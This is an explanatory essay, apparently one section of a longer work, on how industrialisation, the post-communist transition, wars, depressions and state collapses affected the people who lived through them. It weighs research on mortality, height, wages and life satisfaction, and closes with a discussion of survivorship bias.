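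For *Childhood and Child Labour in the British Industrial Revolution* (2010), Jane Humphries collected more than 600 autobiographies by working men and recorded when each had started work. Boys born before about 1790 typically started at eleven or twelve. Those born in the next sixty years typically started at around ten, and many at seven or eight. Factories were only part of the reason. Families were large, men's wages often could not support them, and a great many boys had lost a father to death, desertion or the army. Boys without fathers went to work early because their mothers had no other way to feed the younger children.

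Both historians can be right, since they are often describing the same people at different ages. A boy who went into the mill at eight, lost his schooling and grew up stunted might at 25 be earning more than his father ever had, and might be free to criticize his foreman to his face. Griffin agrees that children did badly. Her writers can't tell us whether their freedom as adults made up for their childhoods, because none of them could have had that freedom without going through that childhood. They also had decades to come to terms with their early years before they wrote about them.

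### Born in 1790, born in 1850

A boy born in 1790 probably started work around 1800. By Allen's figures, real wages did not grow between 1800 and 1830, so at 40 he earned no more than men had earned when he was ten. By then he had also lived through the last years of the war with France, when prices were highest, and if he was a weaver, he had been ruined. If he lived to 60, he saw average wages rise by nearly a fifth, too late to help him much. He might have gained a choice of employers, cheap cotton shirts and a chapel or club where people listened to him. The Reform Act of 1832 did not give most men like him a vote.

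A boy born in 1850 was less likely to survive infancy if his parents lived in a large town than if they lived in the country, and he may have grown up shorter than his grandfather. But between the ages of 10 and 40 he would have seen real wages rise by about 60%, at Allen's rate of 1.61% a year. The law limited children's hours in the mills and required some schooling. As an adult he could join a legal union, and most male householders got the vote in 1867 or 1884. His sister still had no vote, though from 1870 a married woman could keep her own earnings. Neither had known the weaver's cottage, with its freedom to start late on Monday, so they were unlikely to miss it.

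War and high food prices caused some of the harm to the older man, especially before 1815, and the Corn Laws kept bread expensive until 1846. Allen treats both as incidental because his model reproduces the pause without them. This isn't conclusive, because a model can fit the record and still leave out a real cause. Allen's model was also built to explain a fall in labour's share of income, and Crafts's figures suggest that the share hardly fell. The causes also overlap, since heavy government borrowing for the war took savings that might have paid for mills and houses.

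Machines severely harmed particular groups, such as the croppers, the threshers and, after about 1820, the hand weavers. Together these groups made up hundreds of thousands of families, but a minority of the country. Machines are much harder to blame for the slow growth of the average wage. If Crafts is right, wages grew slowly mainly because productivity grew slowly while population grew fast. In that case, earlier or more widespread machinery would have left most workers better off, though it would have ruined some trades sooner.

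People's shorter lives were due more to conditions in the towns than to industry itself. Industry drew people there, but their houses could have been built with drains. By the 1840s engineers knew how to bring in clean water and carry sewage away. The ratepayers who elected the town councils often refused to pay for it, and the large towns did not become much healthier until the 1870s.

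## What happened to people when communist economies were dismantled?

Under communism, the state owned most workplaces, set prices and found nearly every adult a job. From 1989, governments across eastern Europe and the Soviet Union dismantled this system, some much faster than others. Russia freed most of its prices on a single day, 2 January 1992, and sold or gave away most of its large state enterprises over the next three years. Industrialisation, by comparison, took most of a century to spread through Britain's trades. The post-communist governments kept registering deaths, and researchers could soon survey people freely, so we know far more about this upheaval than about industrialising Lancashire in 1810.

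### The deaths

The early 1990s brought an estimated 7 million extra premature deaths to the post-Soviet states, 4 million of them in Russia, according to Azarova, Irdam and colleagues (2017), in *The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns*. UNICEF counted only 3.26 million in eastern Europe over the whole decade, a figure that appears in Azarova, Scheiring and colleagues (2021), *Did Alcohol Policy Really Cause the Postsocialist Mortality Crisis?*

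The two totals may not cover the same countries, and such estimates also depend heavily on how many deaths the researcher would have expected without the upheaval. Russia had about 148 million people, and its yearly death rate rose from 11 per thousand in 1990 to nearly 15.5 in 1994. Assuming the rate would otherwise have stayed at 11 gives about 670,000 extra deaths in 1994 alone, while assuming it would have risen to 12.5 anyway gives about 440,000.

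Deaths in Russia rose sharply. *Recent Mortality Trend Reversal in Russia* (Timonin, Danilova and colleagues, 2017) puts life expectancy in 1994 at 57.4 years for men and 71.7 for women. The main problem was deaths among working-age men, and those aged 35 to 44 died at a rate 74% higher in 1994 than in 1989.

Other countries fared very differently. Grigoriev, Jasilionis and colleagues (2026), in *Geographical divides in male premature mortality in the CEE–FSU European region*, tracked death rates among men aged 20 to 64. Between 1990 and 1994 the rate rose from 1,113 to 1,875 per 100,000 in Russia and from 1,090 to 1,773 in Latvia. In Czechia it fell throughout. It started falling in Poland and Slovakia around 1990, just as communism ended, and in Hungary a few years later. So the end of communism didn't have to cause large numbers of deaths, which leaves the rise further east to be explained.

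### Vodka and the anti-alcohol campaign

Most researchers agree that alcohol was the immediate cause of many of the deaths. *The changing relation between alcohol and life expectancy in Russia in 1965–2017* (Danilova, Shkolnikov and colleagues, 2020) compared yearly changes in life expectancy with yearly changes in deaths from alcohol poisoning. Between 1984 and 2003 the two had an almost perfect negative correlation (−0.95 for men and −0.94 for women). Poisoning accounts for less than 2% of Russian deaths, so it can't have changed life expectancy much by itself. Danilova and her colleagues treat poisoning deaths as a sign of how many people were drinking dangerously, since binges also lead to heart attacks, accidents and fights.

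It is harder to say why people drank so much more. The state gave up its control of alcohol almost overnight, and street kiosks began selling cheap spirits. At the same time, people were losing their jobs and savings, employers were paying wages months late, and the police had lost control of the streets. Stress could have driven people to drink, or they could have drunk more because they could afford to. In the survey by Azarova and colleagues, men who did not work in the 1990s were 40% more likely to die between 1992 and 1998 than unskilled manual workers who drank and smoked about as much. That fits the stress explanation, but illness could also explain it, because sick men are less likely to have a job.

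Bhattacharya, Gathmann and Miller (2012), in *The Gorbachev Anti-Alcohol Campaign and Russia's Mortality Crisis*, offer a rival account in which the upheaval matters much less. In 1985 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, cut vodka production, raised the price by about a quarter two years running and banned shops from selling it before two in the afternoon. By 1988 state alcohol sales had fallen by more than half. People distilled more at home, but not nearly enough to make up the difference. They estimate that the campaign prevented about 400,000 deaths a year. It officially ended in October 1988, though vodka stayed scarce and expensive until about 1991. In their account, heavy drinkers who had survived because of the campaign then went back to drinking, and many died a few years later than they otherwise would have.

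The researchers tested this by comparing Russian regions. The regions that drank most before 1985 had the largest fall in deaths during the campaign and the largest rise after it, as this account predicts. The pattern held after adjusting for local income and employment. Deaths also fell and then surged in the Baltic republics, which had the same campaign. The swings were smaller in Soviet republics with large Muslim populations.

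In their 2021 reply, Azarova and colleagues reran the analysis without the Russian Far East and found no evidence for the rebound in the rest of the country, where about 80% of Russians live. This weakens the case for the rebound less than it seems to, because they chose which regions to leave out partly by checking which ones influenced the result most. They also point to Hungary, which had no such campaign. The death rate among Hungarians in their late thirties was nevertheless 45% higher in 1994 than in 1988.

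We can roughly estimate how much of the fall in Russian male life expectancy the campaign could explain. Male life expectancy was 64.4 years in 1965 and 61.7 in 1984, a decline of about 0.14 years per year. On that trend it would have reached about 60.3 by 1994. The campaign lifted it back to roughly its 1965 level, and it then fell by seven years, to 57.4. About four of those seven years were a return to the old trend. Either postponed deaths or harm from the transition itself would have to explain the other three, which took life expectancy below that trend.

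Male life expectancy recovered by 3.8 years between 1994 and 1998, but then the rouble collapsed, many people lost their savings again, and deaths rose for another five years. Deaths postponed by Gorbachev's campaign can't explain this second surge, which came a decade after the campaign ended. I therefore think they explain a large share of the early fall in life expectancy, but not all of it.

### Did fast privatisation make it worse?

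Stuckler, King and McKee (2009), in *Mass privatisation and the post-communist mortality crisis*, blamed mass privatisation in particular for the rise in deaths. They counted a country as a mass privatiser if it moved at least a quarter of its large state enterprises into private hands within two years, using vouchers for citizens and giveaways to managers and workers. Across the post-communist countries from 1989 to 2002, these programmes were associated with a 12.8% rise in death rates among men aged 15 to 59. Male unemployment rose by 56%, which they suggested was one way privatisation caused deaths. Where more than 45% of people belonged to a club, church, union or other organisation, the estimated rise in deaths was only 3.4%, too small to distinguish from zero.

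This caused a row, partly because it seemed to imply that the economists who had advised these governments were responsible for many deaths. Earle and Gehlbach (2010), in *Mass Privatisation and the Post-Communist Mortality Crisis*, reanalysed the data with three changes. They recalculated which countries counted as mass privatisers. They allowed a short delay before a policy could affect deaths, since a factory sale in December could hardly have caused deaths the previous spring. They also allowed each country its own trend in mortality, because otherwise a rise in deaths that began before privatisation could be attributed to it. According to UW–Madison, Gehlbach's university, any one of these changes greatly weakened the correlation, and any two reduced it to zero or made it negative.

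Earle and Gehlbach also found no link between privatisation and deaths across Russian regions, and little sign that it had raised unemployment. *Did Mass Privatisation really increase post-Communist male mortality?* (Gerry, Mickiewicz and Nikoloski, 2010) used the same data as the original study and reached much the same conclusion.

Critics also pointed to Poland, which had "shock therapy" without Russia's rise in deaths, as the World Bank's *Mass privatization and mortality* notes. But Poland privatised its large firms slowly, and its shock therapy mainly meant freeing prices and cutting subsidies in January 1990. Czechia is a better counterexample because it handed out much of its industry through vouchers in the first half of the 1990s while its death rates kept falling. Stuckler and his co-authors could answer that many Czechs belonged to clubs and unions, but that would mean fast privatisation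 was deadly only in some societies, and a comparison of a couple of dozen countries isn't enough to show which ones.

### Twenty Russian towns

In the 2017 study, Azarova and colleagues tried to get round these problems by comparing towns within Russia. They picked towns of 5,000 to 100,000 people where a single enterprise dominated employment. In ten of them, that enterprise had transferred at least 90% of its shares to private owners within two years. In the other ten, it had never transferred as much as half within two years. The researchers paired fast towns with slow ones that had been similar just before the reforms on eight measures, including death rates, alcohol poisonings, wages, doctors and pollution (Irdam, King and colleagues, 2016, *Mortality in Transition*).

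To learn about people who had died, the researchers surveyed their relatives in 2014 and 2015. They visited every fourth household along random routes and asked people about their parents, siblings and first husbands, which produced usable histories for 12,086 men. Between 1992 and 1998, 10.6% of the men in the fast towns died, compared with 9.3% in the slow towns. After adjusting for age, education and occupation, the death rate was 17% higher in the fast towns. After also adjusting for drinking, smoking, marriage and poverty, it was 13% higher, with a margin of error from 1% to 26%. If privatisation made men drink more, that last adjustment removes some of the effect the researchers were trying to measure. The estimates for women were about as large, but too few women died for the researchers to be sure of them.

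Two checks make the result more believable. The two groups of towns had similar death rates between 1985 and 1991, before privatisation. Relatives who lived elsewhere for most of the 1990s died at the same rate whichever kind of town their family came from.

But the study has real weaknesses. It relied on people's memories of events more than twenty years earlier. It left out people who had moved away, and families in which nearly everyone had died were less likely to have anyone left to interview. It recorded drinking habits at the time of death for the dead but at the time of the interview for most of the living, so the two groups are hard to compare. With only twenty towns, a couple of unusual ones could matter a lot. When the researchers allowed for differences between towns, the margin of error on the 17% ran from 1% to 36%. Matching on eight measures also can't rule out other differences,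 such as a worse-run factory that its managers wanted to get rid of.

Even taken at face value, the result leaves most of the crisis unexplained. If fast privatisation had raised the 1994 death rate of working-age men by 17% everywhere in Russia, the rate without it would have been about 1,600 per 100,000 instead of 1,875. That is still far above the 1,113 of 1990, so nearly two-thirds of the rise would have happened anyway. Slow privatisation doesn't seem to have merely delayed deaths, however, because the gap in death rates between fast and slow towns was just as wide between 1999 and 2006.

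### Children born at the start of the reforms

Economic disruption can also harm babies, whose growth suffers if their mothers are short of food or the local clinic has stopped working. *Transition from Plan to Market, Height and Well-Being* (Adserà, Dalla Pozza and colleagues, 2019) used a 2016 survey that asked adults how tall they were. It covered more than 50,000 households, most of them in 29 post-communist countries. People born in the year their country freed its prices, or the year before, were about 1 cm shorter than older and younger people there. That is roughly half the fall in height among British men born towards the middle of the nineteenth century.

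To isolate the effect, the researchers compared countries that freed their prices in different years. If one country did so in 1990 and another in 1993, a child born in 1990 would have been a newborn when reform started in the first country but three in the second. The researchers measured how far each group fell short of the height expected from the rising trend in its own country. Anything else that stunted every child born in 1990 would have affected both countries, so it wouldn't look like an effect of reform.

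They then tested whether the result held up. The effect disappeared when they dated the shock to 1989, when the Berlin Wall fell, or to 1991, when the Soviet Union ended. People born in the early 1990s in Cyprus, Germany, Greece, Italy and Turkey were no shorter than their neighbours. Parents who chose to have children in such bad times might have differed from other parents, so for Russia the researchers also compared children of the same mother. The child born around the start of reform was still shorter, but this comparison included far fewer families, and the result was only marginally significant once they allowed for a general trend.

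It is less certain that the reforms are what stunted these children. Average height had stopped rising a few years before governments freed prices, and some governments freed them because the old economy was already failing and the shops were empty. Falling national income accounts for only 0.1 to 0.2 cm of the gap. Worse health care and, in Russia, a shortage of meat seem to account for some of the rest. The researchers found no effect on people who were in the womb or going through their adolescent growth spurt, although both are important times for growth. They blame imprecise dates, since they knew only each person's birth year.

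The damage was concentrated in Russia, the Caucasus, central Asia and other poorer parts of the region. Within countries, however, the children of educated parents lost about as much height as other children, so the harm did not fall mainly on the poor.

By 2016 these shorter adults were 13 to 20 percentage points more likely than others to have a degree, and slightly more satisfied with their lives, by about 0.1 on a five-point scale. These advantages should not be credited to the hardship. Universities were expanding just as these people reached eighteen, and many of those born after them were still studying. The extra satisfaction also disappears when the researchers replace the single starting year with a measure of how far price reform had gone. People who had been 18 to 25 when reform began, and were starting their working lives when the jobs disappeared, were slightly less satisfied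 than others more than twenty years later.

### Twenty years of dissatisfaction

Life satisfaction in the region fell in the early 1990s along with output. Richard Easterlin found in *Lost in Transition* (2009) that life satisfaction recovered more slowly than output. People grew happier with what they could buy but less happy with their work, health and family life. Life satisfaction fell most among people over thirty and those with less education.

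Sergei Guriev and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya then showed, in *(Un)Happiness in Transition* (2009), that people in post-communist countries were still less satisfied with their lives than people with similar incomes elsewhere. They attributed this to unstable prices and jobs, worse public services, greater inequality, and skills that had lost their value. For example, a fifty-year-old engineer who had spent her career designing parts for a Soviet tank factory was unlikely to find another use for her skills. The gap was much wider among older people, as one would expect if the loss of useful skills were part of the cause.

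Adserà and colleagues report that the gap was still there in 2010 and 2011 and disappeared only afterwards. It may have closed partly because the financial crisis made people in countries such as Greece much less satisfied. But satisfaction also recovered in the formerly communist countries, and by 2024 the *World Happiness Report* ranked Lithuanians under thirty as the happiest young people in the world.

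Reformers can reasonably take comfort from this, but the gap closed late. Someone who was 55 when the reforms began was about 75 by then, if still alive, and the 2016 average does not include the men who died in 1994.

### East Germany and Poland

East Germany's economy changed so fast that its people should have suffered terribly if speed alone did the damage. They adopted West Germany's currency on 1 July 1990, which immediately exposed their factories to western competition. Industrial output fell by about half within a year. Employment fell by around a third in three years, and by the end of 1994 the privatisation agency had sold or closed nearly all the state firms. Couples were so frightened that births fell by more than half between 1989 and 1993.

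But male life expectancy dipped only briefly before climbing towards the western level. Life satisfaction dropped in 1991 and then rose for most of the decade. Paul Frijters, John Haisken-DeNew and Michael Shields, in *Money Does Matter!* (2004), attribute more than a third of that rise to higher household incomes.

The difference was that West Germany paid, sending the east roughly 4 or 5% of its own output every year. Pensions went up, nearly two million people at one point drew short-time pay for jobs that barely existed any more, and hundreds of thousands retired early. East Germans also got working courts, hospitals and banks almost at once, and they could move west, as more than a million did. This support protected their health and living standards much better than their place in society. It didn't bring back their jobs, unemployment stayed far above the western rate for two decades,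 and many people felt like strangers in their own country.

Poland may be the more useful case because, like almost every other country, it had no rich counterpart next door to support it on that scale, though western governments did forgive about half of what it owed them. Unemployment rose from almost nothing to 16% in four years. The government let large numbers of older workers retire early or draw disability pensions, and spending on pensions nearly doubled as a share of national income. Economists complained about the expense for years, but it gave a laid-off Polish welder of 55 a small, regular income, while a Russian welder of the same age might officially still have a job but not have been paid for months.

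### China's slow road

China began its reforms in 1978 and changed the old system gradually. Under its "dual-track" pricing, a steel mill that owed the state 80 tonnes at a low official price still had to deliver them, but it could sell anything beyond that at whatever price buyers would pay. Nobody lost their existing supplies, and every producer had a reason to make more. As markets grew, the planned share became less important, and the government could eventually drop it with little disruption. Output grew quickly from the start, and life expectancy continued to rise.

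It isn't clear that Russia could have succeeded by reforming slowly, as China did. Jeffrey Sachs and Wing Thye Woo argued in 1994 that China grew because some 70% of its workers were farmers, who could move into new workshops without old factories having to close. Most Soviet workers were already in state industry. The Soviet Union had also tried partial reform under Gorbachev, which left shops empty. China's path was not entirely calm, since inflation in 1988 helped cause the protests that the army crushed the next year.

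China also shows that people can suffer from gradual reform when it takes away what they relied on. Most villages lost their cheap collective health insurance in the early 1980s, when farming went back to households. In the late 1990s state firms laid off more than 25 million people who had expected a job, a flat and a pension for life. *China's Life Satisfaction, 1990–2010* (Easterlin and three co-authors, 2012) found that satisfaction fell for roughly the first half of those two decades and then partly recovered, while output per person grew at least fourfold. The early surveys covered mainly cities, so they probably miss farmers who were doing better. In the cities, at least, satisfaction followed a pattern similar to eastern Europe's, even though output didn't collapse. Easterlin and his colleagues blame unemployment and the loss of the old safety net. Satisfaction fell most among the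 poorest.

### Speed or protection?

These cases suggest that protecting people mattered more than the speed of change. East Germany changed faster than Russia, and few people died as a result. China changed slowly, yet its city workers became less satisfied when the guarantees ended. Belarus kept most of its industry state-owned, and male life expectancy there still fell through the 1990s, though more slowly and by less than in Russia.

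I wouldn't put much weight on any one of these comparisons. The countries that protected people were also richer and closer to western Europe, and their people drank less vodka. Their governments could still collect taxes, whereas Russia was losing its old state along with its old economy, so its leaders could not have paid pensions as generous as Poland's in 1993 even if they had wanted to.

Even in the study of the twenty towns, it is also hard to separate the effect of rapid privatization from the effect of losing social services. A big Soviet factory often ran the clinic, canteen, nursery and holiday camp, and owned the flats. When the factory was privatized, the town usually lost these too. In most places local councils were supposed to take over the services, but they didn't have the money to run them properly. People in towns that privatized slowly kept their doctors as well as their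 jobs, so the lower death rate there may have had less to do with the pace of privatization than with the services that survived. If so, a government that had found another way to run the clinics might have sold the factories just as quickly with fewer deaths.

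## What did wars, depressions and the fall of states do to those who survived?

Studies of great upheavals mostly describe the survivors, often decades later. Later surveys could not include the Russian men who died in 1994 or the 39 million people who died in Europe because of the Second World War. Some survivors suffered lasting harm and others hardly any, and much depended on their age at the time and whether their families ever recovered.

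### Children of the Second World War

*The Effects of World War II on Economic and Health Outcomes* (Kesternich, Siflinger and colleagues, 2012) uses interviews from 2008 and 2009 with people aged fifty and over in thirteen European countries. The interviewers recorded life histories, including where people had lived each year and whether they had ever gone hungry. The researchers left out Spain because of its civil war. Their main comparisons cover nearly 20,000 people.

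They counted people as exposed if they had lived in a country at war, such as Poland, Germany or Greece, during the war years. In effect, they tested whether the gap between older and younger people was wider in these countries than in Denmark, Sweden and Switzerland. Comparing only older and younger Poles would have mixed the effects of the war with everything else that changed between generations. They also allowed for sex, family circumstances in childhood and the country's income when each person was ten.

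| Outcome late in life | Difference for people exposed to the war |
|---|---|
| Diabetes | 3.5 percentage points more common |
| Heart disease | 2.0 points more common |
| Depression | 2.8 points more common |
| Schooling | about 0.6 years less |
| Ever married, women | 1.7 points less likely |
| Life satisfaction, from 0 to 10 | 0.12 lower |
| Height and household wealth | no clear difference |

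Women married less because so many young men had died. Germany in 1946 had 72 men for every 100 women aged 15 to 45.

Most of these differences look small for such a terrible event. By comparison, people who grew up in poor homes had four fewer years of schooling than people from well-off homes, and their life satisfaction scores were 0.42 lower. But the war figures are averages over everyone in the war countries, including people in places that saw little of it. If the whole loss of satisfaction were concentrated in a tenth of the people counted as exposed, each of them would have lost 1.2 points. Germany also occupied Denmark for five years, so treating the Danes as unexposed probably makes the war look slightly less harmful than it was.

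Living close to the fighting affected mental health more than heart disease or schooling. People whose region saw three or more months of combat had about as much heart disease, and lost about as much schooling, as people in war countries who saw little or none. But compared with unexposed people, depression was 4.9 points more common among them and their satisfaction was 0.23 lower, against 2.0 points and 0.07 for those who saw little or no combat. The university's release on the published version, *The long shadow of World War II* (2014), gives a depression figure of six points for the worst-hit areas, so the exact size depends on the analysis.

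Much of the physical harm may have come from hunger and broken families, which spread far beyond the battlefields. About one German child in four had no father at home at age ten, roughly twice the usual share. Children from the best-off homes lost almost no schooling to the war, while other children lost about two-thirds of a year or more.

People were recalling events from more than sixty years earlier, which is a weakness. But their reports of hunger peak when and where historians would expect, in Greece in 1941–42, the Netherlands in 1944–45 and Germany in 1946–47. Havari and Peracchi (2014) also link war and hunger in childhood to worse health and less schooling, but they call their evidence descriptive, so it can't by itself show that the war caused these outcomes.

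The youngest children may have suffered most. *The consequences of abuse, neglect and cyber-bullying* summarises research by Akbulut-Yuksel, Tekin and Turan comparing German cities that the Allies had bombed more and less heavily. People who were under five when the war began, or were born during it, had worse mental health in their late fifties to seventies if they came from more heavily bombed cities.

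### Old enough to help

Age also made a difference in the Great Depression. For *Children of the Great Depression* (1974), the sociologist Glen Elder studied 167 people born in Oakland, California, in 1920 and 1921, whom researchers had followed since childhood. He called a family deprived if it had lost more than about a third of its income between 1929 and 1933, and compared its children with those of families that had lost less.

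The Oakland children were old enough to help their families. Boys found paid jobs, and girls took over housework when their mothers went out to work. The sons of deprived middle-class families tended to settle on a career early, and by middle age they had done at least as well as men whose families had suffered less. Children of deprived working-class families benefited less, since their parents had few resources and could seldom pay for college.

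Elder later compared them with children born in nearby Berkeley in 1928 and 1929. The Berkeley children were too young to earn anything and depended entirely on parents who were often worried and quarrelling. The boys did worst, and as teenagers those from deprived families were less confident and hopeful than boys from families that had kept their incomes. Girls fared better, apparently because hardship drew them closer to their mothers.

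Many of the Berkeley boys caught up as adults, which Elder credited partly to military service, because it got them away from home and helped pay for their education. In *Veteran Status and Men's Health Trajectories in Later Life* (2010), Wilmoth and London similarly found some evidence that service could be a turning point for the health of men from disadvantaged childhoods. Men disabled by their service had worse health in later life.

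Elder's groups were small, and nearly all the children were white Californians. They also came of age during a long boom, which matters because teenagers who learn to work hard in a depression benefit from it only if they can later find jobs.

The Great Depression may have harmed the later health and careers of people who were babies at the time. Duque and Schmitz (2025), in *Early-Life Exposure to the Great Depression and Long-Term Health and Economic Outcomes*, compared people born in different states and years. Those who faced worse conditions early in life had worse jobs in their prime, and worse health and higher mortality in old age. The gap widened as they aged. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Fewer bank deposits, shorter lives* (2025) describes a study that used falling bank deposits to measure how badly the Depression hit each county. A fall of one standard deviation, a typical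 difference between counties, shortened life in old age by about 1.7 months for people who were in the womb or under one at the time. That is a small loss for any one person, and an earlier study found no link between being in the womb during the Depression and later disability or chronic disease.

### How layoffs can kill while death rates fall

In *Life and death during the Great Depression*, Tapia Granados and Diez Roux (2009) report that US life expectancy rose from 57.1 years in 1929 to 63.3 in 1933, even though unemployment reached 22.9%. Of the six major causes of death they examined, only suicide became more common, and it accounted for less than 2% of deaths. Between 1920 and 1940, life expectancy rose most when the economy shrank. Their model predicts a gain of almost 1.9 years when output falls by 5%, and a slight loss when it grows by 5%.

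They suggest several reasons. In a boom, people work longer and faster, sleep less, and smoke and drink more. Factories injure more workers and put out more smoke, and there are more cars on the road. Traffic deaths fell sharply in 1932, the worst year of the slump.

The rise in life expectancy from 1929 exaggerates the Depression's benefit, because an influenza epidemic had made the winter of 1928–29 unusually deadly. In *Race and life expectancy in the United States in the Great Depression*, Bruckner, Ima and colleagues (2018) projected the 1900–1929 trend forward and found that life expectancy for the whole population stayed within the predicted range. So the Depression didn't visibly raise mortality, but it may not have lowered it either.

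Nonwhite Americans, most of whom were Black, did gain more than the trend predicted. Between 1929 and 1933 their life expectancy rose by about eight years, for both men and women. Bruckner and his colleagues wonder whether this was because fewer Black southerners were moving north. If northern cities were deadlier than the South, a slump that kept people at home could have saved lives. They couldn't test this with their data.

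Some recent slumps have also coincided with lower mortality. *The long-term effect of the Great Recession on European mortality* finds that rising unemployment after 2008 was associated with gains in life expectancy, which were still present eleven years after the crisis began. But Russia's economic collapse in the early 1990s coincided with a great many deaths.

For people who lose a good job, however, the danger is well established. Sullivan and von Wachter's *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009) matched Pennsylvania earnings records to death records up to 2006. It followed men who kept the same main employer from 1974 to 1979, then left between 1980 and 1986 as the firm shrank by at least 30% from its peak. Their death rate was 50 to 100% higher than expected in the year after they lost their jobs, and still 10 to 15% higher twenty years later. If the increase lasted, a man laid off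 at 40 would lose 1 to 1.5 years of life. Men close to retirement lost little.

Firms might have laid off sick men first, which would make layoffs look deadlier than they were. To check this, Sullivan and von Wachter also compared whole firms, counting the men who stayed along with those who left, and mortality still rose in firms that cut jobs. They think lost earnings explain much of the long-run effect. Laid-off men's earnings stayed 15 to 20% lower, and given the usual relation between earnings and death rates, a loss that large would account for half to three-quarters of the extra deaths. But stress or depression might have lowered both earnings and health, so the share of deaths caused by lost earnings is uncertain.

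Both findings can be true because they concern different people. In a hypothetical workforce of a million, 5,000 people die in a normal year. During a recession, 50,000 workers lose long-held jobs and their death rate doubles, which adds 250 deaths. If the death rate of the other 950,000 falls by 6% because they drive less and work shorter hours, that prevents 285 deaths, so total deaths fall by 35.

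The timing also differs. Most of the extra deaths in Pennsylvania came many years after the layoffs, while Tapia Granados and Diez Roux could look for delayed effects only up to three years later. They point out that other researchers have looked for effects after longer delays and found none, but a modest rise in deaths among a minority is hard to see in national figures.

This explanation fits an ordinary recession better than the 1930s. If a fifth of the workers in the example lost long-held jobs and their death rate doubled, the death rate of everyone else would have to fall by a quarter to make up for it. A smaller share of the unemployed in 1932 may have lost such secure jobs, and those who did may have felt less shame when their neighbours were out of work too. Better hygiene and medicine were also lowering death rates throughout the period, which could have hidden some of the harm.

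### When the tax collector stops coming

American families in the 1930s still had a government, which eventually provided relief and public jobs. When a state falls, people lose its courts and roads but escape its tax collectors and recruiting officers. Historians disagree about whether ordinary people were better off after such collapses.

The political scientist James C. Scott thought the fall of a state often left survivors better off. In *Against the Grain* (2017), he describes how the first states in Mesopotamia depended on grain, which is easy to tax because it ripens above ground at a predictable time and stores well. Rulers needed people to grow it, so they captured workers in war and tried to stop others from leaving. When such a state broke up, people stopped building palaces and keeping written records, and later scholars called what followed a dark age. Scott suspects that many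 of the state's people had moved away to farm, herd or fish without paying taxes.

Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge, extends this argument to later empires in *Goliath's Curse* (2025). His "Goliaths" are societies in which a few people dominate everyone else and control their labour, and he argues that the fall of these societies often left ordinary people freer and healthier. He doesn't expect the same of a collapse today, because few people could feed themselves without large systems of trade, and states have nuclear weapons.

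The archaeologist Bryan Ward-Perkins reached a much gloomier view by looking at what people owned. In *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005), he shows that under the empire even fairly humble households had well-made pots from distant workshops, and many had tiled roofs. Both became rare in much of the west after the fifth century. The decline was worst in Britain, where potters even stopped using the wheel. Because poor families had used these goods too, Ward-Perkins rejects the idea that only the rich lost out. He also notes that armies burned towns and carried people off as the empire collapsed.

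Skeletal evidence gives some support to Scott and Kemp. Nikola Koepke and Joerg Baten (2005) collected measurements for more than 9,000 people across Europe and found that average height stagnated under the Roman emperors, then rose in the fifth and sixth centuries. In central Italy, men were about two centimetres shorter in Roman times than in the Iron Age or the Middle Ages. Height reflects food and illness in childhood, so Roman comforts apparently did not guarantee a healthy childhood.

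Escape from taxes is only one possible reason for the later gain. The population fell, which left more pasture and so more milk and meat for each person. Fewer people lived in crowded towns, where disease spread easily. Taller people from the north moved into the former empire, and some of the skeletons must be theirs. Many Romans of the early empire cremated their dead, so a large part of the population left no bones to measure.

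Signs of disease in bones are also hard to interpret. In 1992 James Wood and colleagues pointed out that an illness usually takes time to mark a skeleton. Someone who dies within a week leaves unmarked bones, while someone strong enough to survive for years may leave scarred ones. A cemetery full of unmarked skeletons could therefore belong to a healthy village or to one where disease killed quickly.

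The bigger difficulty is that archaeologists can often date a burial only to within a century or so, which is too vague to separate the people who saw the state fall from their great-grandchildren. Heights may show that children were better fed once life had settled after Rome's fall, but they can't show that the transition was bearable. Ward-Perkins and Kemp could even both be right about the same farmer, who might have drunk more milk than his ancestors but had a worse roof.

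Somalia is a modern case with better records. Its government fell in 1991, and the economist Peter Leeson (2007) compared the last years of the old regime with the years 2000 to 2005. Fourteen of 18 measures of welfare had improved, including life expectancy and infant mortality. But the baseline was low, since the old government had bombed one of its own cities, and the comparison leaves out the civil war and famine of the early 1990s, which killed a few hundred thousand people.

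### Does a little adversity help?

Some people say that hard times made them stronger, and one well-known study partly supports this. Mark Seery, Alison Holman and Roxane Silver (2010) asked about 2,400 Americans which of 37 bad events, such as serious illness, divorce, violence and natural disasters, had happened to them, and surveyed their mental health several times. Those who had been through a few such events were less distressed and more satisfied with their lives than those who had been through many or none.

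Perhaps people learn to cope with misfortune by experiencing it. But the researchers couldn't assign misfortunes at random, and people who report none may be unusual in other ways. For instance, someone with few friends and no partner has fewer people to lose and no marriage to end.

Even if a little adversity does help, people don't need an upheaval to get it. More than nine in ten of these Americans had experienced at least one of the misfortunes on the list, although their country was rich and had seen no war on its own soil for generations. War tends to bring several misfortunes to the same people, as it did to Germans who lost a father and a home and then went hungry. On Seery's evidence, people who suffer several misfortunes do worst.

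Claims of growth after trauma rest on weaker evidence. Psychologists usually measure this growth by asking people how much they have changed for the better because of what happened, for example in their relationships or sense of strength. To answer, people have to remember what they were like before, and they may remember wrongly. Cathy McFarland and Celeste Alvaro (2000) found that people who had been through distressing events saw more improvement in themselves partly because they belittled their former selves.

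Patricia Frazier and her colleagues (2009) tested such reports more directly. They questioned a large group of students twice, about two months apart, and picked out 122 who had been through a trauma in between. The growth these students reported had little to do with how their answers had changed, and those who reported more growth had tended to become more distressed. Saying that one has grown may be a way of coping with pain that hasn't gone away. But two months is too short to rule out real growth over several years.

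### The people nobody interviews

Survivorship bias is the error of judging an event only by those who came through it. An upheaval can even seem to make people happier. Suppose that in a town of 100 people, 80 rate their lives at 7 and the other 20, who are poor or ill, rate theirs at 4. The average is 6.4. A war then kills 15 of the 20 and 5 of the 80. If every survivor's rating drops by 0.3, the average among them is

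(75 × 6.7 + 5 × 3.7) / 80 = 6.51

Everyone is now either dead or less satisfied, yet the average has gone up.

Memoirs come from an even narrower group of survivors, since their writers must also be able and willing to tell their story, as the British working-class autobiographers were. Primo Levi, who survived Auschwitz, warned in *The Drowned and the Saved* (1986) that "we, the survivors, are not the true witnesses", because those who suffered the worst had died or could not speak of it. Readers also prefer writers who overcame something, so publishers have little reason to print memoirs by people whom a war simply left poorer and sadder.

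The bias can also exaggerate the harm to survivors. Armies pick healthy young men, and if a war kills them while weaker men stay at home, the survivors will look less healthy than their generation would have been without the war, even if it did them no harm. Researchers therefore have to find out who died in each case. Kesternich and her colleagues believe that the people most affected by the war were less likely to live until 2009, which would mean that their figures understate the damage.

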